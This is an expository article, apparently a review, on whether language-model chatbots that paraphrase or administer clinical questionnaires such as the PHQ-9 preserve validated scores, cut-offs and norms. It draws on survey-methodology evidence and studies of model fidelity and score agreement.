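Suppose a chatbot puts three of the PHQ-9's nine items into gentler language, and the average score on each rises by 0.4 points even though nobody is more depressed. The average total then rises by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 27. Many patients score just below the cut-off of 10, so even a rise this small can bring some of them up to it.

No individual's answer can rise by 0.4. One way to get that average is for each reworded item to have a 40% chance of moving a patient up by one step, independently of the other two. A patient who would have scored 9 on the printed items then needs only one of the three answers to move, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A patient who would have scored 8 needs at least two to move, and a patient who would have scored 7 needs all three. Take an invented clinic where 150 patients already score 10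 or more:

| Total on the printed items | Patients | Chance of reaching 10 after rewording | New positive screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 6% | 4 |
| 8 | 50 | 35% | 18 |
| 9 | 40 | 78% | 31 |

The clinic now has about 203 positive screens instead of 150, an increase of 35%. The rewording has had much the same effect as lowering the cut-off, which nobody decided to do.

If the rewording always added 1.2 points, the clinic could work this out and subtract it. It can't do that if the chatbot softens items only for patients who seem upset. Those patients probably differ from the others in how depressed they are, so the clinic can't tell how much of their higher scores comes from the wording.

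### Changes that are easy to miss

A paraphrase can alter the recall period, which for the PHQ-9 is the last two weeks. Kalton and Schuman explain that over a longer period people forget more but are less prone to "telescoping", or remembering something as more recent than it was. A paraphrase that says "lately" leaves each patient to choose a period. A patient who thinks of the last three days, all of them bad, could reasonably answer "nearly every day".

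A paraphrase can also turn a question about frequency into one about intensity. Asked "How bad has your sleep been?", someone with two dreadful nights and twelve good ones might say "terrible", and a model might record a 3. On the printed item, the same person would mark "several days", which scores 1. The strength of the wording also affects answers, as in the "forbid" example. More people will admit to feeling "a bit low" than to feeling "hopeless".

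Splitting an awkward PHQ-9 item into two questions can change its score. One item asks about "poor appetite or overeating". Suppose a patient ate too little on four of the last 14 days and too much on another four. The printed item covers all eight days, which is "more than half the days" and scores 2. If a model asks about the two problems separately and keeps the higher score, the item scores only 1, because each problem occurred on four days. Adding the two scores would give the right answer for this patient, but the total could exceed the item's maximum of 3 for a patient with more of both.

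A leading tone can pull people toward an answer, partly because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Schuman and Presser found that 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed when the statement put more blame on social conditions. A friendly "You've been sleeping better, haven't you?" might have a similar effect.

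The order in which an interviewer offers the answers can change what people report, even about plain facts. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which interviewers asked whether family income was above each of a series of amounts. 37.5% of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more when the interviewers started at $5,000 and went up, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and went down.

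Words that add no content can still change people's answers. Researchers at the University of Michigan asked some people, "What health problems have you had in the past year?" They asked others the same question after two sentences that introduced the topic and said everyone in the survey got this question. People given the longer version reported more health problems. Their answers may well have been more complete, since people tend to underreport illness. But a chatbot that adds a reassuring sentence before each item makes much the same change, so its patients' scores may differ from those of people who saw the items alone.

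### What "bothered" means to respondents

The printed wording doesn't always work as its developers intended, although all of this assumes that it does. The PHQ question is about how often problems have "bothered" the respondent, but the answer options are in days. Panayiotou and colleagues found that few people follow this instruction as written. Their study included 503 people from the general population, who took part online, and a clinical sample of 349. The percentages for the clinical sample cover 342 people because seven had missing data.

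The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had overslept nearly every day for a week but were comfortable with it, and then to answer the item about sleeping too much. Someone who isn't bothered by oversleeping should answer "not at all". The researchers also asked participants how they had interpreted the instruction when they filled in the questionnaire earlier, and how they would interpret it in future.

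| | General population | Clinical sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversleeping example** | | |
| "Not at all" (as instructed) | 54.7% | 15.5% |
| "Nearly every day" | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| Another answer | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| **Earlier answers** | | |
| How often problems bothered them (as instructed) | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| How often problems occurred | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Both | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| **Future answers** | | |
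| How often problems bothered them (as instructed) | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| How often problems occurred | 37.8% | 35.4% |
| Both | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Thinking about the difference did not persuade people to adopt the official reading, and in the clinical sample even fewer planned to follow it in future. Oversleeping is an unusual example, though, because most symptoms of depression do bother people. Both groups also answered slightly adapted versions of the questionnaire.

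Clinicians may misread the results as well. Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, asked 1,408 outpatients and 87 mental health clinicians what the scores reflected. About 79% of the clinicians thought they reflected symptom severity, but about 11% of the patients had answered by severity alone, and most had combined severity and frequency.

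The effect of this confusion on scores is less clear. Panayiotou and colleagues found no difference in total scores between people who read the instruction differently, after adjusting for age and gender. But the readings did seem to affect what the items measured. For eight of the 11 items they examined on another depression questionnaire, the correlation with the matching PHQ item differed notably between people who answered by frequency and those who answered by how often they were bothered.

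In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) had 23 depressed patients record every day which symptoms they had and how burdensome these were, and fill in the PHQ-9 every week. Frequency and burden were so closely related that neither predicted the weekly score once the analysis included the other. With so few patients this is tentative, but it suggests that the PHQ-9 can track whether a patient is getting better or worse even if the patient misreads the instruction.

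Two readings of the same item can show the same change over time and still give different totals. Suppose a patient has a symptom on 13 of the last 14 days and is bothered by it on nine of them. The item scores 3 if the patient counts every day with the symptom and 2 if the patient counts only the bothersome days. If the numbers a month later are nine and five, the scores are 2 and 1. The patient improves by one point under either reading, but the choice of reading can change whether the total reaches a cut-off.

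### When an interviewer explains the question

An interviewer who notices this confusion may want to clear it up, but doing so can lower scores. In the randomised trial that epocrates summarised, 200 American adults with depression or anxiety answered the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety, twice in one telephone call. Before the second round, interviewers told one group to count symptoms only if they were bothersome. This lowered PHQ-9 totals by about 2.6 points. Anxiety scores in that group fell by an average of 3.2 points, while scores in the control group changed little. More than half of the people who heard the explanation dropped into a lower severity band, compared with about 12% to 15% of the controls.

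The effect might be smaller if interviewers gave the explanation at the start, because people who hear a clarification after answering a questionnaire may take it as a hint that their first answers were too high. But even a one-point drop would move many patients across a boundary.

The interviewers' explanation matched the official instruction. But the people who supplied the published norms, and the patients whose answers showed that 10 was a good cut-off, presumably misread that instruction about as often as everyone else. The cut-off therefore already reflects their misreadings. If a patient would normally score 11 and the explanation lowers this to 8, the patient now screens negative, even though the new answers may follow the instructions better.

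A better remedy is to change the questionnaire for everyone and test it again. Panayiotou and colleagues note that dropping "bothered by" might make people's readings more consistent, but would turn the PHQ into a measure of frequency. Their co-author Zachary Cohen suggested emphasising the phrase instead, and said that researchers would first need to show that this solved the problem, according to the University of Arizona's *Confused by the doctor's questionnaire?*

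Going beyond the bare question doesn't always make data worse. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, Michigan researchers had interviewers give extra instructions, ask respondents to promise careful answers, and comment on how they were doing ("You answered that quickly"). In a small study of media habits, 86% of people interviewed this way said they had watched television the day before, compared with 66% of people interviewed normally. For reading the newspaper's editorial page, the figures were 38% and 55%. People seem to have become more willing to admit to watching television and less inclined to exaggerate their reading, although the researchers had no independent record of what anyone had watched or read. The interviewers chose their comments from a prepared list, and the researchers tested the instructions, promises and comments together against ordinary interviewing. *Conversational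 interviewing*, which lets interviewers explain what a question means, also needs to be tested as a separate procedure.

Private explanations do more damage when some interviewers give them and others don't. Suppose 20 interviewers each carry out 50 PHQ-9 interviews, and each is equally likely to explain "bothered" or not. If the explanation lowers scores by 2.6 points, the interviewers' averages will tend to lie 1.3 points above or below the middle, which is a variance of 1.3² = 1.69. Suppose also that people who hear the same instructions have scores with a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. The share of the total variance that comes from the interviewers is then

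*ρ* = 1.69 ÷ (25 + 1.69) ≈ 0.063

Answers to the same interviewer are now slightly alike, so each extra interview adds less information. The variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.063 ≈ 4.1

The 1,000 interviews therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 240 interviews by people who all kept to one script. An analyst could correct for much of this with a record of which interviewers gave the explanation, but interviewers who think they are just helping someone understand the question have little reason to write it down.

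## Do scores survive when a model rewrites the items?

Survey researchers who test wording effects often choose pairs of questions to see whether the answers change. A language model's rewrite of a questionnaire is usually meant to keep the meaning, so it might do less harm. A few research teams have tested this on real respondents, but with small samples and models that are now old.

### A depression questionnaire with 67 variants

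*Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent* (Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. People get tired of answering the same questions, and completion rates for repeated health surveys can be as low as 48%. Varying the questions might keep people interested.

The researchers used an eight-item depression scale from PROMIS, a family of health questionnaires with standardised scores. Each item is a statement such as "In the past 7 days, I felt worthless", which people rate from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). ChatGPT and GPT-3 reworded the statements as 178 questions. A psychologist ranked these and kept the ones that matched the purpose of the original, and the researchers removed any that might involve suicide. This left 67 variants, seven to 11 per item.

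In April and May 2023, 105 American adults took part online, randomly assigned to three groups of 35. An animated character called Marie asked them eight questions a day for two weeks, and they chose their answers from a menu. One group heard the same standard questions every day. Another heard a randomly chosen variant of each question. The third heard variants along with jokes, anecdotes and sympathetic replies that a model had written. On day 15, participants filled in the PHQ-8.

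Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items agree with each other, was 0.65 for the variants and 0.76 for the standard questions. Scores correlated with the PHQ-8 at 0.80 or more in all three groups. Yun and colleagues also ran an alignment analysis, which fits the linear factor model to each group and puts the groups on a common scale where their intercepts and loadings match as closely as possible. It attributed 98% or more of the differences between groups to some groups being more depressed than others, rather than to items working differently across groups. They concluded that the variants had kept the scale's reliability and validity.

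The benefit to engagement was uncertain. Of the people who heard variants without jokes, 97% completed at least seven sessions, compared with 80% of those who heard the standard questions, but the difference across the three groups wasn't statistically significant. People who heard the standard questions were more likely to complain about repetition.

The data don't fully support the conclusion about validity. A correlation with the PHQ-8 suggests that the variants measured something close to depression, but it can't show whether they raised or lowered scores. The alignment analysis has a similar weakness. If every variant were easier to agree with than the standard question by about the same amount, the analysis would attribute the higher scores to greater depression among the people who heard variants. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing average scores, since random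 assignment should have made the groups about equally depressed. The article doesn't include that comparison or a test of a cut-off.

The sample was also small, with only 93 people finishing, or about 31 per group. With 31 people, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.62 to 0.90. No group heard the published items exactly as written, because the researchers had turned even the standard statements into questions so that Marie could ask them.

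Some of the variants that the psychologist approved ask about something else:

| Original statement (past 7 days) | Approved variant | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| I felt depressed | "Have you been experiencing changes in your sleep patterns?" | Asks about sleep instead of mood |
| I felt like a failure | "How often do you feel like you're not contributing enough to society?" | Drops the seven days and asks about a narrower worry |
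| I felt unhappy | "Have you noticed yourself feeling unhappy more frequently than usual?" | Asks about a change, so someone who is always unhappy could answer "never" |
| I felt that nothing could cheer me up | "Do you rarely feel happy or uplifted when you're feeling low?" | "Never" could mean never happy or never in this state |

Other variants ask about "the past day" or the time since the last conversation. A shorter period makes sense in a daily questionnaire, but the published norms come from people who were asked about a week.

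Because the analysis grouped all the variants of an item together, a variant that raised scores and one that lowered them could cancel out in the group results, but they don't cancel out for one person on one day. Someone whose mood hasn't changed may score higher on Tuesday than on Monday just because Tuesday's questions were easier to agree with. This is a serious fault in a questionnaire meant to track change, and it could also explain why the variants had a lower alpha.

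### Rewriting without a human filter

The psychologist and the research team rejected 62% of the models' suggestions. The results therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot that paraphrases items during a conversation without anyone checking the wording.

*ChatGPT improves readability in validated spine patient-reported outcome measures* (Abdelmalek, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model's rewrites without a filter. In February 2024, ChatGPT 4.0 rewrote 77 questionnaires for spine patients at a sixth-grade reading level. The prompt told it to preserve the meaning, response options, scoring and number of items. A spine surgeon then compared each rewritten questionnaire with the original.

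Despite these instructions, 46 of the 77 questionnaires (60%) had at least one content error. ChatGPT altered or removed response options in 23% of the questionnaires, dropped or simplified the time period in 18%, and merged separate items in 16%. In a question about back pain, it cut six possible answers to three, removing the distinction between pain that comes and goes and pain that stays the same. It changed the most severe answer on a neck pain item from "the worst imaginable" to "very bad". It also changed a PROMIS item about how much pain had interfered with daily activities over the past week into a question about how much pain "stops" people from doing them, with no time period. Someone who does every activity despite pain could truthfully answer "not at all" to the new version.

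Only one surgeon judged the errors, and no patients filled in the new versions, so this study can't show how much the scores would change. Newer models probably follow such a prompt more closely. But the errors are easy to overlook because the rewritten text is easier to read, with improvements on all nine measures of reading level.

Asking respondents which version they prefer would not reveal the problem either. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber et al., 2025), a model adapted an American climate survey for South Africa. The 118 South Africans who compared the two versions found the adapted questions slightly clearer and less biased. That helps someone writing a new survey, but people can't tell from reading a question whether it would have changed their score.

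### Two ChatGPT versions of one questionnaire

A paraphrase can also change which people a questionnaire measures well. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, using the Body Awareness Questionnaire, which has 18 statements about noticing things like bodily rhythms and the first signs of illness. They had ChatGPT produce two alternatives. For the close version, they gave it a detailed prompt with sample questions, and it reworded the original items one by one, in the same order. For the loose version, the prompt described only the topic and the format. The researchers randomly assigned 178 people to one of the three versions.

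Alpha was 0.84 for the original, 0.78 for the close version and 0.82 for the loose one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then used factor analysis to estimate how many separate traits lay behind the answers. They found one for the original and the close version, but two for the loose version.

That difference is less clear than it seems. The method keeps a second factor if its *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the variation in answers the factor accounts for, is above a threshold. The second eigenvalue was 2.18 for the original, just below its threshold of 2.25, and 2.20 for the loose version, just above its threshold of 2.15. The eigenvalues were almost the same, and the thresholds differed partly because more people answered the loose version.

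The results for the close version are more relevant to a chatbot that paraphrases. The researchers estimated each item's *difficulty*, which is higher when people need more of the trait to give a high rating. If ChatGPT had kept the items' meaning, their order of difficulty should have stayed about the same. But the second item went from fifth easiest to hardest, and the first went from easiest to eleventh easiest. Most of the others moved only a few places, and the rank correlation between the two orders was about 0.56. Fewer than 60 people answered each version, so chance would have caused some of this reshuffling.

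The close version also differed in *information*, a measure of how precisely an item tells people apart at each level of the trait. The original items gave most of their information about people with middling body awareness, while ChatGPT's paraphrases spread theirs over a wider range. Both ChatGPT versions gave slightly more information in total than the original. But a clinic most needs precision near its cut-off, and a paraphrase with a good alpha could still be less precise there.

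Angelelli and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. Each person answered only one version, so the study can't show whether anyone would have scored the same on another.

### Scores inferred from a conversation

Some systems drop the printed items. The model instead talks with the person about the same topics, then infers how they would have answered the items.

In *ConvScale*, Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten statements such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way". One part of the system checks whether the person has said enough about an item, and another writes the next question. A third picks out the relevant remarks and uses them to choose a score on the original answer scale. Eighteen people completed both the interview and the ordinary form, half of them doing the interview first.

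The average scores from the interview and the form did not differ significantly, either overall or on any item, but with 18 people this is weak evidence that they were equal. On the first item, all the scores that differed between the two methods did so in the same direction, but the difference still wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Overall scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.58. Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.60 for the interview and 0.85 for the form. Six of the ten interview items did not load on a common factor, compared with one item on the form, although a factor analysis of 18 people is very unstable.

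Participants then reviewed 72 items on which the two scores disagreed, out of 180 in total, and kept the score from their own form for 31 of them. Their most common complaint was that the system had too little evidence, often a single example. One person had described keeping to a goal but knew of many occasions when they hadn't. They had also explained what they do in unforeseen situations, but said this didn't mean they handle them well. The form is meant to summarise a person's whole experience, and a short interview covers only a small part of it.

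In 38 cases, participants preferred the system's score, and some said they had been too hard on themselves. They may have been right, but they had read the system's written reasons before choosing, so a fluent argument may have persuaded them. Even if the interview scores were more accurate, they wouldn't be comparable with published scores.

Combining questions causes other errors. *Scale-to-Dialogue* (Wang, 2026) tested a system that asks three questions to cover six daily symptoms related to the menstrual cycle. Wang simulated users' answers by taking real symptom ratings from 36 people who menstruate and generating sentences to match each rating. A small language model then tried to recover the ratings from the sentences. It recovered 91% exactly when each question covered one symptom, but only 77% when each covered two.

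Fatigue was scored least accurately, with 62.5% of ratings exactly right. The system asked about it together with sleep, and people describe poor sleep and low energy in similar words. The model tended to score both absent and moderate fatigue as low. Before the test, Wang had set a limit of 0.05 on how much agreement the shorter conversation could lose and still count as no worse, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimated loss was 0.062. The test answers were written to match a rating, and real answers would probably be harder to score.

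### The Beck scale through ChatGPT

The Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen has seven items, each with four statements scored from 0 to 3. The self-blame statements range from not blaming oneself to blaming oneself for anything bad that happens. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the scale into a fixed series of questions for a custom version of GPT-4o. The model asked three questions about self-blame, for example, and people answered in their own words. It then matched their combined answers to one of the four statements.

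The researchers recruited 115 people at a psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China. Psychiatrists had diagnosed 28 of them with depression. Each person talked to the chatbot and filled in the PHQ-9, and the order alternated between participants.

The chatbot separated people with and without depression well. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with depression would have the higher chatbot score about 95% of the time, counting ties as half. For the PHQ-9, the figure was 86%. But chatbot and PHQ-9 scores correlated at only 0.45, compared with 0.93 among 20 people in an earlier pilot that Jin, Bi and colleagues published under the same title. A developer who had stopped after the pilot would have greatly overestimated how well the two questionnaires agreed.

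The best cut-off may also have moved. The published cut-off for the Beck scale is 4, but 3 worked best for the chatbot.

| Cut-off on the chatbot version | Depressed people missed, out of 28 | False alarms, out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (published) | 6 | 2 |
| 3 (best in this sample) | 3 | 10 |

The chatbot may have given lower scores than the printed form would have, or the difference may be chance, since the "best" cut-off varies a lot between small samples, as it does with the PHQ-9. At a cut-off of 3, the chatbot correctly detected 25 of the 28 depressed people, a sensitivity of 89%, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%. The researchers also excluded people with severe depression for safety reasons, so the results don't show how the chatbot scores them.

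None of the 115 people filled in the printed Beck scale, so the study can't show whether the chatbot gives the same scores. Another 67 students took both versions, but the article reports only their satisfaction, which was slightly higher with the chatbot. The article also doesn't compare individual items, so a reader can't tell whether the model misread answers about self-blame more often than answers about, say, sadness.

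### Correlation and agreement

Two versions of a questionnaire are interchangeable if each person gets nearly the same score on both. Correlation can't show this, because it ignores a shift that affects everyone equally. Suppose five patients answer the PHQ-9, with its cut-off of 10, and a reworded version adds two points to every total:

| Patient | Original | Reworded | Positive on original? | Positive on reworded? |
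|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | No | No |
| B | 7 | 9 | No | No |
| C | 8 | 10 | No | Yes |
| D | 9 | 11 | No | Yes |
| E | 12 | 14 | Yes | Yes |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the number of positive screens rises from one to three.

A measure of *agreement* counts the shift as an error. One such measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, is

2 × covariance ÷ (variance of original + variance of reworded + squared difference in averages)

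Both sets of scores have a variance of 6.8. Their covariance is also 6.8 because the two sets move together perfectly. The averages are 8 and 10, a difference of 2. The coefficient is therefore (2 × 6.8) ÷ (6.8 + 6.8 + 2²) = 13.6 ÷ 17.6, or about 0.77.

A person's scores on two versions can also differ when the versions have equal averages. Suppose both versions have the same average and a standard deviation of 5 points, and their scores correlate at 0.80. The differences between a person's two scores then have a standard deviation of 5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.80)), or about 3.2 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, one person in 20 will score at least 6.2 points higher or lower on the second version, which is more than the five-point width of the PHQ-9's middle severity bands. Even in the HopeBot study, where agreement was 0.91, 28% of participants fell into a different severity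 band.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives a real example of the same problem. Two models read the same interviews and ranked people by severity of depression almost equally well. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on their own PHQ-8, one model would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss only one.

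A developer can correct part of this by resetting each model's threshold. In that study, doing so with the PHQ-8 scores of 40 participants raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and reduced how often two models disagreed about a person from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which people to flag, and moving a threshold can't fix that.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on alpha. Across 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method, alpha was typically 0.91 but had almost no relation to how well the scores identified people with depression. A model can form one overall impression of a person and give every symptom a matching score, which produces a high alpha even if the impression is wrong.

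### Keeping the old name and norms

A developer who calls a reworded scale "the PHQ-9" implies that the evidence for the original questions also applies to the new ones. According to Abdelmalek and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration advises that changing an established questionnaire may require further evaluation.

The developer first needs a fixed set of wordings to test. If a program chooses one of Yun and colleagues' variants for each of the eight items, it can produce more than 21 million different questionnaires. Nobody can test them all, but researchers can estimate the difficulty and loading of every variant and adjust the scores accordingly. PROMIS already does something similar with large banks of tested items, so people who answer different items can still get scores on a common scale. A developer who mainly wants variety could rotate those items instead of having a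 model write new ones. If the model composes questions during the conversation, there are no fixed variants to test, so the developer has to validate the whole system as a new instrument.

Next, people should check the content. *Translation and linguistic validation of 24 PROMIS item banks into French* gives an idea of the usual standard. Two translators worked on the items, a third reconciled their versions, and a fourth translated the result back into English. Three more people reviewed it, and interviews then tested how respondents understood the questions. Of 590 items, 577 needed no changes after the interviews. A model can speed up the drafting. *Leveraging large language models in patient-reported outcome measure development* (Mara and Rybak, 2026) proposes using models in the early, language-heavy stages of writing a questionnaire, while keeping people involved and applying the usual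 standards for validity.

Careful wording doesn't show that the scores match, so the developer needs to have the same people answer both versions, in random order. Another group should answer the original twice, because scores vary somewhat even when the questions stay the same. The developer should report the average difference between versions, how widely individual differences vary, and how many people fall on different sides of a cut-off depending on the version. The developer also has to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and show that the real one is smaller, because, as ConvScale showed, a lack of significant differences isn't enough.

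Total scores can match even when individual items have shifted in opposite directions, so the developer also needs to compare each item's intercept and loading. This takes a much larger sample than any of these studies had. The sample should include severely depressed people and many people who score near the cut-off, where a small shift changes the result.

To keep the published cut-off, the developer has to compare the new version's results with diagnostic interviews by clinicians who haven't seen the scores. Keeping the norms requires showing that the general population would score about the same on both versions. If the scores differ in a regular way, a conversion table may be enough. If the model also interprets free answers, the developer needs to repeat at least part of this work whenever the model changes.

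A reworded scale that fails these tests may still be useful, and might even detect depression better than the original, just as the Beck chatbot detected it better than the PHQ-9 in Zhengzhou. But it needs its own name, cut-off and norms, so that a doctor doesn't read a 10 on the new scale as a 10 on the old one.

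## How faithfully do models administer questionnaires and interviews?

Telling a model to deliver the published items as printed spares the developer from validating a paraphrase, but only if the model follows the instruction. *Fidelity* is how closely a model's words and actions match the protocol. Studies of AI interviewers more often report whether people liked the interview, or whether the final scores looked right, than what the model asked.

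### Errors on three medical forms

*Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* contains the most direct count of errors. Liu and colleagues collected 32 forms that hospitals use to check on patients after treatment. The forms had between 10 and 146 questions, and more than half included branching. The researchers picked three for testing. The first had 10 questions about how pain affects daily life, and the second had 45 about quality of life. On both, patients chose one option from a list for every question. The third had 53 questions about general health, some of which allowed several answers or had blanks to fill in, and rules for skipping questions.

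Liu and colleagues tested Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1, each as an *end-to-end system*, in which the model controls wording, order, branching and scoring. The prompt contained the whole form, the skip rules, the conversation so far and instructions to follow the form. Qwen-plus also played three patients. One gave short, clear answers, another gave clear but rambling ones, and the third gave vague or off-topic ones.

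All three models handled the 10-question form well. On the longer forms, they made these errors:

| Error | Form | Qwen-plus | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered a question | 45 questions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| | 53 questions | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Repeated a question | 45 questions | 19 | 16 | 29 |
| | 53 questions | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Skipped or missed a question | 45 questions | 6 | 4 | 1 |
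| | 53 questions | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Ended too early | 45 questions | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | 53 questions | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Branched wrongly | 53 questions | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Each patient went through "10 rounds" with each model on each form. If this means 10 conversations, each number in the table is out of 30, which would explain why none is higher than 29. GPT-4.1 would then have repeated itself in almost every conversation about the 45-question form. It never finished that form within the 80-turn limit.

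A model is more likely to make at least one mistake on a longer form, even if its error rate per question stays the same. If a model had a 1% chance of altering each question, independently of the others, it would deliver all nine PHQ-9 items unaltered 91% of the time, but all the questions on a 45-question form only 64% of the time.

This doesn't explain the difference between the two longer forms. If GPT-4.1 altered a question in 8 of 30 conversations about the 45-question form, its error rate was about 0.7% per question. At that rate, it should have altered a question in about nine conversations about the 53-question form, but it did so in 18. The 53-question form's skip rules and mix of question types probably added more difficulty than its eight extra questions. Qwen-plus and GPT-4.1 repeated themselves less on this form, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because Qwen-plus ended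 20 of those conversations early and had less time to repeat anything.

The models altered questions most often when talking to the vague patient. Because the changes varied by patient, a clinic couldn't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, just as it couldn't for a chatbot that softens items only for upset patients. But the count of altered questions doesn't separate harmless changes from ones that would have changed an answer, so the effect on scores could be small.

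The models also interpreted answers less accurately on the longer forms than on the short one, where they recorded about 90% correctly. They had trouble with questions about frequency and sometimes recorded answers that weren't among the permitted options. The trouble with frequency questions is worrying for depression screening because every PHQ-9 item asks about frequency, although the PHQ-9 is about as short as the form the models handled well.

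### Protecting coverage but not wording

Liu and colleagues also built a version with a *controller*, ordinary software outside the model that decides which step comes next and what may be changed. Qwen-plus still wrote the questions and interpreted the answers. The controller returned to any unanswered questions and applied the skip rules before moving on. This version interpreted answers accurately on all three forms. It also took 64% fewer turns than the end-to-end systems on the shortest form, 48% fewer on the middle one and 28% fewer on the longest.

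The system with the controller needed fewer turns because it merged questions. Before the conversation, the model sorted similar questions into groups and wrote one conversational question to cover each group. The designers intended this because they had heard human interviewers combine questions in recordings of real follow-up calls, and they thought patients might struggle with the clinical wording on the forms. The controller therefore ensured that every question received an answer, but not that the questions kept their original wording. If Liu and colleagues had counted altered questions in this version too, it would probably have done far worse on that measure than the end-to-end systems.

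Combining questions may be fine for a hospital that wants to know whether a patient has quit smoking, but it is a problem for a validated scale, because people may answer a combined question differently from the separate ones. In Wang's test of a menstrual symptom diary, the model recovered fewer ratings correctly when one question covered two symptoms.

The improvement in accuracy is also hard to attribute to the controller. When interpreting an answer, the model was given examples of similar exchanges with their correct interpretations. The researchers had generated those examples using the same three simulated patients they used in the test, so the examples matched how these patients talk more closely than they would match how real patients talk.

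### HopeBot's scores

Simulated patients can't show whether a chatbot gives real people the same scores as a printed form. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the PHQ-9 chatbot, gives more detail about the 132 adults who tried both. GPT-4o sorted each answer into one of the four options, and ordinary code then calculated the score, so the model couldn't make arithmetic errors.

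In this article, agreement between the two sets of scores was high (0.92), and the average difference was only 0.05 points. Even so, 37 people (28%) moved into a different severity band.

Those results are compatible, because small differences can move people between bands. The two scores differed by 1.26 points on average, ignoring direction, and most PHQ-9 bands are five points wide. If people's scores are spread evenly within the bands, about 25% (1.26 ÷ 5) should cross a boundary, even if the chatbot didn't misunderstand anyone badly.

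Some people's scores changed by more. The *limits of agreement*, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two measurements, ran from −4.24 to 4.15. Someone who scored 10 on the form could score anything from 6 to 14 with the chatbot. Thirty-nine people scored 10 or more on the form, and 37 did with the chatbot. These totals can't show how many people crossed the cut-off, because those who moved up cancel out those who moved down.

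The near-zero average difference is more reassuring. The limits of agreement imply that individual differences had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so with 132 people, the average difference has a margin of error of about ±0.4 points. If GPT-4o had softened the items and so raised the average total by 1.2 points, as in the invented clinic with three reworded items, this study should have detected it.

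That assumes people answered the chatbot afresh. Everyone filled in the form first and talked to HopeBot later in the same session, so they could remember what they had marked. A person who has just ticked "several days" for poor sleep may give that answer again whatever words the chatbot uses. Memory would raise the agreement and could hide an effect of wording. The conversation might instead lower the agreement, because HopeBot chatted with people for up to 20 turns before the first item, and some participants said that its guided prompts made them overthink their answers.

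Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and recommend alternating it or leaving more time between the two versions. No group filled in the form twice, so the study also can't show how much of the four-point range comes from HopeBot.

The article also doesn't report whether GPT-4o read the items as printed. The researchers reviewed logs from internal test runs to check the order of the items, their coverage and the scoring. But a third of participants asked HopeBot to clarify an item or the scoring, and the article doesn't analyse HopeBot's answers. In the telephone trial, explaining the word "bothered" lowered PHQ-9 totals by 2.6 points.

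Checking the wording would have been fairly easy. Each of the 132 conversations included nine items, so there were 1,188 deliveries to compare with the printed text. If a researcher had compared them all and found no changes, the true rate of alteration would very likely be below 3 ÷ 1,188, or about 0.25%. This estimate uses a standard approximation for an error that never occurs in a sample, and assumes the deliveries are independent.

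### AI interviewers on the telephone

Survey firms usually tell human interviewers to read questions exactly as written. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, recommends rigorously testing AI interviewers on this and other "hard" rules, such as not offering definitions and not guessing which option a respondent meant. If a respondent answers "most of the time", for example, the interviewer shouldn't record "often" without asking. The guidance rates the risk as fairly low when AI only switches between text and voice, moderate when it translates or paraphrases, and high when it can write new questions or change the wording or order.

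The published telephone trials fall short of this. *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) describes a system that tried to reach 75 people in the United States and 2,739 in Peru in late 2024, but only 145 people completed the interview. The researchers reviewed the transcripts of those interviews and found no major inventions, such as questions that weren't in the questionnaire. The system usually noticed when an answer was outside the permitted range.

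The researchers judged this part of the system's work comparable to that of an experienced human interviewer. But no human interviewers used the same questionnaire, and the researchers didn't measure how closely the system kept to its wording. They also analysed only completed interviews, so they left out any call in which a confusing question made the respondent hang up.

The AI was weaker on open questions, where it tended to accept a brief answer and move on. Its interviews averaged seven minutes, while the researchers would have expected about 15 from a human. Accepting brief answers would be a failure in a semi-structured interview but might be good behaviour in a survey that forbids improvised probing, so a fidelity score can only be interpreted relative to a particular protocol.

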